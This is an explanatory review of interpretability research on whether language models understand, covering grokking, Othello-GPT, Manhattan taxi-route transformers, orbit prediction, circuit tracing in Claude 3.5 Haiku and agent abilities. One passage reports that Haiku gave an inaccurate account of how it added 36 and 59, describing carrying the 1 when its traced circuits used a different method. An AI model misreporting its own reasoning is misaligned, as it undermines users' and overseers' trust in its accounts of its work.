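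To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, but removing everything except the five slightly improved them. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines, without changing its accuracy.

"It only multiplies matrices" is nearly true of this network, which also does a few other simple operations, such as setting negative numbers to zero. But it was also nearly true after 1,400 epochs, when the network had memorised its training pairs and could do little else. The description fits the network both before and after it learned to add, so we can't use it to determine whether the network can add. It doesn't identify the algorithm either. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports later work that found two methods in transformers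 trained on this task, one called "Clock" and a less familiar one called "Pizza".

The experiment also complicates the argument from prediction. Once the network had memorised its training pairs, it had hardly any prediction error left to correct. It kept changing because of weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks the weights. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favoured it. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, the networks never generalised. With a large enough training set, however, the delay disappeared, and performance on training pairs and new pairs improved together.

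The change was less sudden than it looked. Nanda and colleagues found that the network built its general method between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while its test results hardly changed. The results jumped only when the memorised answers faded. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, other researchers later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. Their account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method falls back on memorising when researchers continue its training on too few examples.

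*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". That is reasonable if understanding means having a method that explains many cases at once, as the program EQUATION did for falling objects. But the network can add only on this one clock, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it connects its numbers with counting. Millière and Buckner use the experiment more modestly, as a case study in how researchers can discover the algorithm a network has learned and the stages by which it learned it. Researchers have since traced circuits in deployed models too, including Claude 3.5 Haiku.

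### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. On each turn a player places a disc and flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, which changes their colour. A disc can flip many times. To work out the board from a list of moves, one has to know whether each disc has flipped an odd or even number of times, so the problem resembles the coin-tossing machine, but with dozens of hidden bits that affect one another.

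In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the middle, which are filled at the start. One version learned from championship games, and another from games in which a computer picked legal moves at random. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that a network trained on random moves learns which moves are legal rather than how to win.

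The researchers then trained probes that could tell from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, so they also altered the activity until the probe registered a disc of the other colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions changed to moves that would have been legal on the altered board. The 2023 paper found that the board is easier to read if the probe looks for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, which makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players in turn.

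Later researchers disagreed about how much of a board model Othello-GPT had learned. A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong argued that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of the game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. They consider this similarity much stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier experiments.

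In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how trained networks learn a new task. If a network relies on the board, it should treat two lists of moves that lead to the same board as interchangeable in any new task. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few examples, and checked whether lists leading to the same board received the same answer. A transformer already trained on Othello did no better at this than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). The other four designs gave more consistent answers after the earlier training, but all five became worse at telling different boards apart.

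Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the board. The networks often put discs in the wrong places, but the resulting board frequently allowed exactly the right set of moves. They conclude that the networks recover just enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. The networks' original training rewarded only legal moves, so the argument from prediction gives little reason to expect them to recover more.

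A board model and a bag of heuristics are compatible. The probes and interventions test what information the network has, while the heuristics describe how it works that information out. A person following a game also updates the board line by line, using local rules. But a person's rules work for every position, while a collection of learned shortcuts may have gaps. Tests on unusual positions might find those gaps, but further interventions on the discs that the original probes could read won't.

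### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A system can make nearly perfect predictions while having learned almost nothing about their source. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full, but it has no information about the board. If a source has a finite number of states, a model that is *always* right about which symbols can come next must have recovered the source's rules, but the proof of this does not cover a model that is right 99% of the time.

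The researchers looked for this problem in transformers trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. Each training sequence named a starting point and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "southwest". Some transformers learned from shortest routes and others from random ones. The transformers did very well by the usual standards. Nearly all their turns were legal, and on new journeys the transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

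Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. A driver with a street map would accept the same onward routes in both cases, but the transformers frequently didn't. The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the routes generated by the transformer trained on random routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much better, so occasional random errors could not explain the flaws in the transformer's map.

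The researchers also introduced detours, sometimes replacing the transformer's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When they did this at 10% of turns, the transformer trained on shortest routes produced a valid route only 6% of the time. They took this as a sign that an incoherent map causes problems in practice.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) revisited the question by looking inside the networks. It found an accurate internal map of Manhattan in the transformer trained on random routes, the one with the nonsensical map. The table combines results from both studies.

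| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the same onward routes from the same place (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | 6% | 100% |
| Intersections that researchers can read off with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |

To test whether the network used its map, Beckmann and colleagues edited its activity as though the taxi had jumped to a different intersection. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the goal. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections instead. They also found what they call a goal compass, a part of the activity that encodes the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to north, the taxi headed north. When they removed it, the turns were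 still legal, but the taxi seldom reached distant goals.

The researchers traced the errors mainly to failures in how the network tracks its current location. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. On unusual journeys, such as a long ride that is still far from its goal, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another can take over, so the network produces a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern throughout the ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a severe version of the detour test, the share of successful journeys rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so those failures probably had other causes too.

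In the taxi network, intersections that allow the same turns had similar patterns, much as the Othello networks grouped together boards that allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues had treated this grouping in Othello as a sign that a network lacked a proper model. The taxi network had both the grouping and a detailed map. The grouping made errors less harmful, because when the network confuses two intersections, a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

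The new study overturns the 2024 verdict on the transformer trained on random routes but largely confirms the one on the transformer trained on shortest routes, which was the best at finding short routes but had the poorest map. Both were next-token predictors of the same general design, so the difference between their maps came mostly from the training data. A network trained on random routes has to handle every part of the city, while one trained only on shortest routes can manage with knowing much less.

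### Predicting orbits

Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. This is enough to predict where a planet will be, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and applies to much else. According to Newton, a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would end up with anything like this law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

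The researchers then trained the same network a little further to predict the force on each planet. They expected this to be easy for the network if it already represented what Newton's law requires. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none was a sensible law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions.

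Part of this test was harder than it looks, because the force depends on the planets' masses and the network had little chance to learn them. A planet's mass makes almost no difference to its path around a much heavier sun. But the force also depends on distance, which can be calculated from the positions, and most of the formulas ignored distance or used it nonsensically.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to the experimental setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a token. An untrained network has no information about which bins are neighbours. The trained network had only partly learned this, so it couldn't calculate the accurate distances it needed to represent gravity.

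Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They report that transformers then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted the network to the most recent positions, it represented Newtonian forces instead.

The restriction works for planets because a short window contains the whole state. A planet's last two positions give its location and, roughly, its velocity, which is all one needs to calculate what comes next if the sun's mass is fixed. A network that can use a long history can predict just as well by extending a curve, without calculating forces. The coin-tossing machine is different because its state can't be read from a short window.

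This follow-up doesn't fully support the view that good prediction leads to knowledge of underlying laws. The researchers knew which law they wanted, chose restrictions that favoured it, and in the successful versions had the network predict coordinates rather than tokens. Still, the result weakens any claim that transformers cannot learn such laws. The original failure is best explained by what the task rewarded and how the researchers encoded it, details that the phrase "trained to predict" leaves out.

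### A computer made of dominoes

So far, the dispute has been about whether networks have internal models of their sources. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, ask whether having such a model would amount to understanding. They challenge the idea that understanding consists only of representing objects, their states and how those states change, but they don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

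Their main example comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a network of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. Falling dominoes can carry signals, so a large enough arrangement can work as a computer. This one tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes in the input stretch and tips the first. The signal runs through loops that check for divisors. If there is one, a particular stretch of dominoes falls; otherwise, that stretch stays up and another falls.

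The dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall because 641 is prime. Someone who tracks every domino can also explain this by saying that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall, and can trace that back through the whole network. This explanation is true, but the first is much better. A person who grasps it can also tell, without following a single signal, that 643 would leave the same dominoes standing and 642 would not. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that tracking states, however accurately, can leave out the idea that explains a system's behaviour.

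Sceptics and their opponents can both cite the domino machine. "Dominoes knocking each other over" is a true and simple description of it, and that description doesn't rule out the ability to test for primes. But hardly anyone would say that the machine understands what a prime is. The example therefore shows that a machine can perform a task without understanding it, at least for people who think that understanding requires more than the right output.

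Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that a model of the dominoes could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. They answer that if we can add states as abstract as we like, the theory that understanding is having a world model will fit every case without explaining any of them, because we'll have put the understanding into the states ourselves.

That is a good answer to someone who only invents states on paper, but researchers can check whether a state is present in an actual network. "Halfway through a pair" is an abstract property of a run of 1s, yet the theory that Shai and colleagues used predicted what pattern such states should make in a network's activity. Suppose researchers trained a network to predict the dominoes and found activity that separated prime inputs from all others. If changing that activity changed which stretch the network predicted would fall, they would have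 evidence that the network used the distinction, and the experiment could easily have turned out otherwise.

Gupta and Pruthi's other examples are harder to answer in this way. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that someone can check every step of a proof and still not understand it, because they can't see why the steps come in that order. Another example is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory that the electrons in an atom can occupy only certain orbits and jump between them. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi argue that someone who can picture the jumps doesn't understand the theory unless they also know what Bohr wanted to explain, which was why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies. A network couldn't learn what problem Bohr was trying to solve from any amount of data about electrons in their orbits. Physics textbooks describe the problem, so a network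 trained on them would at least have the relevant information.

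## What researchers found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and later models

Nobody knows in advance what a good internal model of ordinary text would look like, so researchers studying a commercial chatbot have to discover what it represents. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

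### Tracing a circuit

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

To get around this, the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the first. Each layer of a transformer has an attention stage, which moves information between tokens, and a stage of neurons, which processes the information at each token. The second network replaces those neurons with 30 million units called features. Its training penalises activity, so few features are active at once. Many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyming sound.

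The design makes a feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier features, so the researchers can calculate how much each one contributed. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as lines. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so a program removes the least important ones and the researchers group similar features by hand.

For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. The graph describes an imitation of Haiku, so the researchers then tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found using a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

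The method leaves out a lot. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tested the imitation on an 18-layer model. When features replaced the neurons, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the prompts, in a set that excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make the output match exactly, but they can't interpret these terms. The method also takes the attention stage as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the last token but not why the model moved it there. Simplifying a graph typically removes nine-tenths of its points and a fifth of the behaviour it explained.

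Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They published them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a guide to how the model usually works.

Outsiders can check the method but not the results for Haiku, because its weights are private. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the tools the company released for tracing circuits in models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring networks' features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

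### Choosing the rhyme first

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that Haiku wrote a sensible line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, since a model could produce the couplet that way.

Researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break in a rhyming couplet, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features also helped to select the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

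When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the last word changed only if they did this at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time. Without an added word, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare".

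Researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not plan ahead in the others, or the replacement model that imitates it may lack the right features.

At the line break, Haiku's activity already included a candidate for the seventh word of the next line, and that candidate influenced the words before it. "It only predicts the next token" is still true of Haiku's output, but people often take the phrase to mean that nothing inside the model concerns any later word, and that is false here.

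Next-token training can produce this kind of preparation. When training adjusts the weights to make "rabbit" more probable at the end of the line, it also adjusts the processing of earlier tokens, because later tokens draw on it. Training can therefore reward a network for preparing a word long before writing it, though it failed to teach Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding networks to plan ahead. The experiment doesn't prove that next-token training taught Haiku to plan, because Haiku also went through post-training, and some kinds of post-training score whole responses, which rewards planning more directly.

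### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers by two routes at once. For 36 + 59, one route uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate an answer near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Both routes need an intermediate step, for a reason that Ameisen and colleagues explain. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Its input is a sum of one term for the first number, one for the second and a constant, so

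input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both inputs on the left are above its threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. Similar arithmetic stops a single threshold unit from computing exclusive-or. Haiku avoids the problem with an extra set of features, each for one combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together they amount to a table of single-digit sums, much like the one children memorise.

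When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for a final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 produced 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92, so this explanation is incomplete.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts without written sums. In a list of references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

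Haiku does look things up in a table, as a sceptic might suspect, but the table holds pieces of sums, which the model combines and also uses in other tasks. Blockhead doesn't combine or reuse its entries. Knowing that Haiku predicts tokens wouldn't have told anyone whether it works this way or like Blockhead.

Haiku didn't describe its method accurately when the researchers asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but when they traced the circuit for this prompt, they found the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do them by a separate process. This supports sceptics who distrust what chatbots write about themselves. It is weaker evidence that Haiku can't add, since both the school method it described and its answer were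 correct.

Llama-3.1-8B, a model with public weights, adds differently. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a 2026 study of the model by Feucht and colleagues. Asked which month comes eight months after June, Llama turns the question into 8 + 6, adds the numbers using 28 neurons in a single layer, and converts 14 back into February. It uses the same neurons for days of the week, hours and ordinary sums. The researchers had expected it to use its separate circular representation of the 12 months, which would have made the conversion automatic.

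### Words the models do not write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activity that a model could put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked their main results on two other Claude models. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a token at some middle layer, and h_final the list at the last layer, which determines the next token. For each layer they calculated

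J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The matrix J measures how small changes at the middle layer affect the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. Multiplying the middle-layer activity h by J and then applying the model's usual output step ranks words by how strongly that activity tends to make the model write them, now or later. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens.

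Researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Some effect like this was bound to occur because the lens selects patterns by their effect on output, so the researchers split the model's full pattern for each concept into the part the lens picks out and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

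Another experiment is more relevant to next-token prediction. The researchers told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" at later layers, then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next token. The model was doing an unrelated calculation while producing that token. In similar trials without an instruction to think about something, the target words almost never appeared in the lens.

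The models also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet continued a story set in the past, it chose suitable words, but "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked Sonnet when the story took place. Similarly, Haiku did addition using a method it didn't report.

The researchers regard the lens as an approximation. It finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

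Gurnee and colleagues compare these reportable representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information conscious. Millière and Buckner had cited the lack of such a workspace as a reason to doubt that current models are conscious. That reason is weaker if the new result holds up, although the information still passes through the layers without the feedback loops that brains have. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. Anthropic invited outside comment, and Dehaene and Naccache say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the company was still revising its report while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

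### Three tiers of understanding

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, two of the researchers behind the later study of the Manhattan taxi networks, have proposed a way to connect such findings with understanding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects hang together. They distinguish three tiers:

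| Tier | What the model has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that unites different descriptions of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Factual links between features, and how to track changes | Michael Jordan plays basketball |
| Principled | A compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts | Addition on a clock with 113 hours |

The Golden Gate Bridge example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model. Researchers found a feature that was active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. The feature was most strongly active only for this bridge, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

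Beckmann and Queloz argue that a feature represents the bridge if it correlates with the bridge, causes the model's behaviour towards it, and helps to explain why that behaviour succeeds. They are answering the sceptical objection that any system that predicts its data efficiently must have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data, so finding one doesn't show that it is *about* anything. Forcing the feature to be active provided good evidence of causation. Whether causation and success are enough for representation is a philosophical question, and some theories of meaning require more.

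Haiku's answer about Texas belongs in the middle tier, although Haiku also used a shortcut. Its method of adding is harder to place because it covers many sums with a few components, as the top tier requires, but also relies on a memorised table and a rough estimate.

### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann have since argued that such mixtures, which they call polyphonic, are normal. They compare a model's layers to panels of jurors. Each day a new panel reads the notes on the table and adds its own, until the last panel has to give one verdict. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner.

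We usually assume that a person who can explain something can also do it, and that someone who fails at it doesn't understand it. Queloz and Beckmann think both inferences are much less reliable for language models, because explaining and doing may depend on different mechanisms, and a bad mechanism may outweigh a good one.

Good performance can also mislead us. In a 2025 experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, GPT-2 learned to sort film reviews reliably into positive and negative ones. But in its training data, some actors' names appeared mostly in good reviews and others mostly in bad ones. Parts of the network used the name to push the verdict one way before the network had processed the whole review. When the researchers replaced the name with one associated with the opposite verdict, the answer often flipped. A sceptic who suspected a shortcut would have been right, but showing it required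 examining the network. Saying that GPT-2 "only predicts the next token" wouldn't have revealed the shortcut, because it came from training the network to classify reviews.

Failure can be just as misleading, because a model may fail at a task despite having a reliable mechanism for it. Rai and colleagues studied language models that made mistakes in balancing brackets. The models contained reliable mechanisms, but unreliable ones outweighed them. When the researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. A good mechanism may also stay inactive, need more steps than a single pass allows, or receive the wrong information, as in the taxi network.

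Researchers who look inside a network can make a related mistake, which Queloz and Beckmann call the localisation fallacy. They find a circuit that a model uses to do a task well, then find cases in which that circuit is inactive. They conclude that the model has no sound method in those cases and perhaps doesn't understand the subject at all. Like the redescription fallacy, this argument leaves out a premise, in this case that the model has no other sound circuit for the task. That premise can easily be false. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, with a penalty for reusing connections, and found several sets that hardly overlapped.

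A crude shortcut is also not enough to show that a model lacks understanding. Haiku's rough estimate would be a poor way to add by itself, but combined with the last digit it gives the right answer. In GPT-2's case, nothing corrected the influence of the actors' names. Researchers therefore have to find out what else contributes to an answer before dismissing it.

This could make claims of understanding impossible to refute, since a defender could blame every failure on interference. Queloz and Beckmann avoid this by defining a model as understanding what it is doing in a given case when the case correctly activates "sound circuitry" and that circuitry controls the output. Sound circuitry means mechanisms that match the structure of the subject closely enough to give reliably correct answers. A model might therefore have a deep grasp of a subject that seldom affects what it writes.

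Mancoridis and colleagues reported a test in which GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme. Given a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third with "soft", then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme. They call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann reply that we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the model lacked a suitable mechanism or had one that was overruled. They are right, but in either case the user gets a poem that doesn't rhyme as it should.

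### Whether structure is enough

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still deny that they amount to understanding. A pocket calculator contains an adding circuit whose states correspond to digits. The circuit works every time and controls the display, yet hardly anyone thinks the calculator understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann offer their definition only for AI models, but it is hard to see why a similar circuit should count as understanding in a language model and not in a calculator.

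They reply that we need some such concept. In one example from Haiku, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and the model has to suggest another symptom to ask about. It suggests visual disturbances, as a doctor would. The graph runs from her symptoms through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, to other symptoms of that condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits its alternative diagnosis, a problem with the bile system.

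To decide whether to trust a model's suggestion, a doctor needs to know whether the model connected the symptoms with the disease or only with words that often appear nearby. The description "it multiplies matrices" is true in both cases. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who draws the distinction the doctor needs will be using the concept of understanding, even if they call it something else.

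They do show that the doctor needs a distinction that the simple description can't provide. But we also trust some thermometers more than others because of how they work, without saying that the good ones understand temperature. A sceptic can accept the doctor's distinction as one between reliable and unreliable mechanisms, and keep "understanding" for something more demanding, such as conscious experience. And if understanding a sum includes knowing how one got the answer, Haiku's false story about carrying the 1 counts against the claim that it understands.

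## Language-model agents and the behaviour of understanding

Critics of the piano comparison claim that a mechanism as simple as next-token prediction could never produce the behaviour of an agent that understands. Companies now build agents out of language models, so we can test this claim by observing what these agents do, without looking inside a network.

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. A program called a scaffold gives the model a task and reads the model's output. When the model writes a command, such as one that runs code or searches the web, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. At every step the model still outputs probabilities for the next token, but some tokens now have effects outside the conversation.

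### A claim that could fail

"The behaviour of an agent that understands" is too vague to test. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) list abilities they think human understanding makes possible, such as drawing analogies, reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances, and testing hypotheses by acting on the world. They thought the models of the time showed only "limited sparks" of these abilities. The table gives four behaviours of roughly this kind, with a test for each.

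| Behaviour | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Solving new problems | A correct answer that appears nowhere in the training text |
| Carrying out long tasks | Days of work, without help, in which later steps depend on earlier ones |
| Correcting its own errors | Finding and fixing a mistake that nobody has pointed out |
| Transferring a principle | Adapting when a relevant detail changes, and ignoring changes that don't matter |

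Biologists already test animals for the last of these. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, describes an experiment by Loukola and colleagues in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. A bee that was only copying would have rolled the same ball, but on their turn the observers rolled the nearest one, although the demonstrator had used one further away.

The word "cannot" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that no token predictor can ever do these things or that token predictors can't do them reliably. One genuine success would refute the first claim. A few impressive cases wouldn't settle the second, because we would need to know how often token predictors fail.

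Gilestro, a neurobiologist who works on insects, asks sceptics to name a test that someone could run, apply the same standard to people and animals, and commit to it before seeing the results. These are sensible rules for a claim about behaviour. Some sceptics have come close to meeting them by predicting what language models would never do.

### Predictions from the mechanism

Bender and Koller supported their octopus argument with experiments on GPT-2, reported in an appendix. They had it continue a scene in which a man called Robinson, chased by a bear, asks a survivalist what to do with some sticks. Of five random continuations, one told him to strap the sticks to his chest and run away, and another to place them over his head, which would stop his heart. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks in text, but not what the words meant.

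They also prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once continued without giving a number. They wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". By a pure LM they meant a language model trained only on linguistic form, so their prediction applied to the same systems as their argument.

It failed almost at once. In May 2020 OpenAI reported that its new base model, GPT-3, got every two-digit addition in a test right when the prompt included worked examples. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only on text, and not yet on human feedback.

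A model's wrong answers are evidence that it lacks understanding only if correct answers would have been evidence that it understands. So if Bender and Koller answered that GPT-3 attached no meaning to its correct sums, they could no longer count GPT-2's wrong answers as evidence that it didn't understand.

The bear is a less clear case. A current chatbot will give Robinson reasonable advice, such as to back away slowly and make himself look large. But the web is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had only two islanders' messages to learn from. Many current chatbots have also learned from photographs and human feedback, which puts them outside Bender and Koller's argument. Good advice about bears therefore doesn't refute their theory, but it removes what looked like vivid evidence for it.

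In another thought experiment, they imagined training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without examples of what any program does when it runs, and then asking the model to execute one. They admitted that this would be unfair and said that this was the point, because the code alone contains no information about how to execute it.

Real code contains more than they allowed for. Programmers publish tests with their programs, and a test might require that a function called "add", given 3 and 5, return 8. That line is well-formed Java, and it pairs an input with an output. A model trained on enough such lines would have some evidence about what programs do, even though it had never seen one run.

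LeCun made a similar prediction in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said he believed that no text explained that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year and a half, chatbots were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

He may have been nearly right that nobody had written the explanation down, but he wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what some text states outright. Stories about waiters carrying trays or cups sliding off tables on ships make much more sense to a reader who knows that things move with whatever they rest on, and a network can lower its loss by learning the same regularity. Because the interview put the explanation into text, a fair test now would have to use other objects.

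LeCun has since made broader claims. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that models like GPT-4 are not the way to superhuman intelligence, and the first reason he gave concerned the capacity to understand the physical world. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him saying that human-level AI won't come from "just scaling up LLMs". This second claim is much harder to check than the table example, because developers do a lot besides scaling up. It could be true even though the earlier prediction was false.

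Gary Marcus used GPT-2's mistakes to argue that it couldn't follow a simple sequence of events. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-3 handled all of his examples well. Critics then published new questions that GPT-3 got wrong. They explained that they had designed the questions to be hard and had dropped any that a related system answered sensibly. This is a reasonable way to show that a model has weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are.

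These failed predictions make it less reasonable to trust someone who infers from a model's training task that it can't do some specific thing, because people who knew the systems well made that inference and were wrong within a year or two. The next such prediction could still be right. Predictions that models would be unreliable have been more accurate.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for models solving new problems, because people can check the proofs. Gilestro describes work by Feng and colleagues (2026), who ran a research agent based on Google's Gemini Deep Think on 700 open conjectures from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent produced apparently new solutions to five. Mathematicians checked all five, and one was translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

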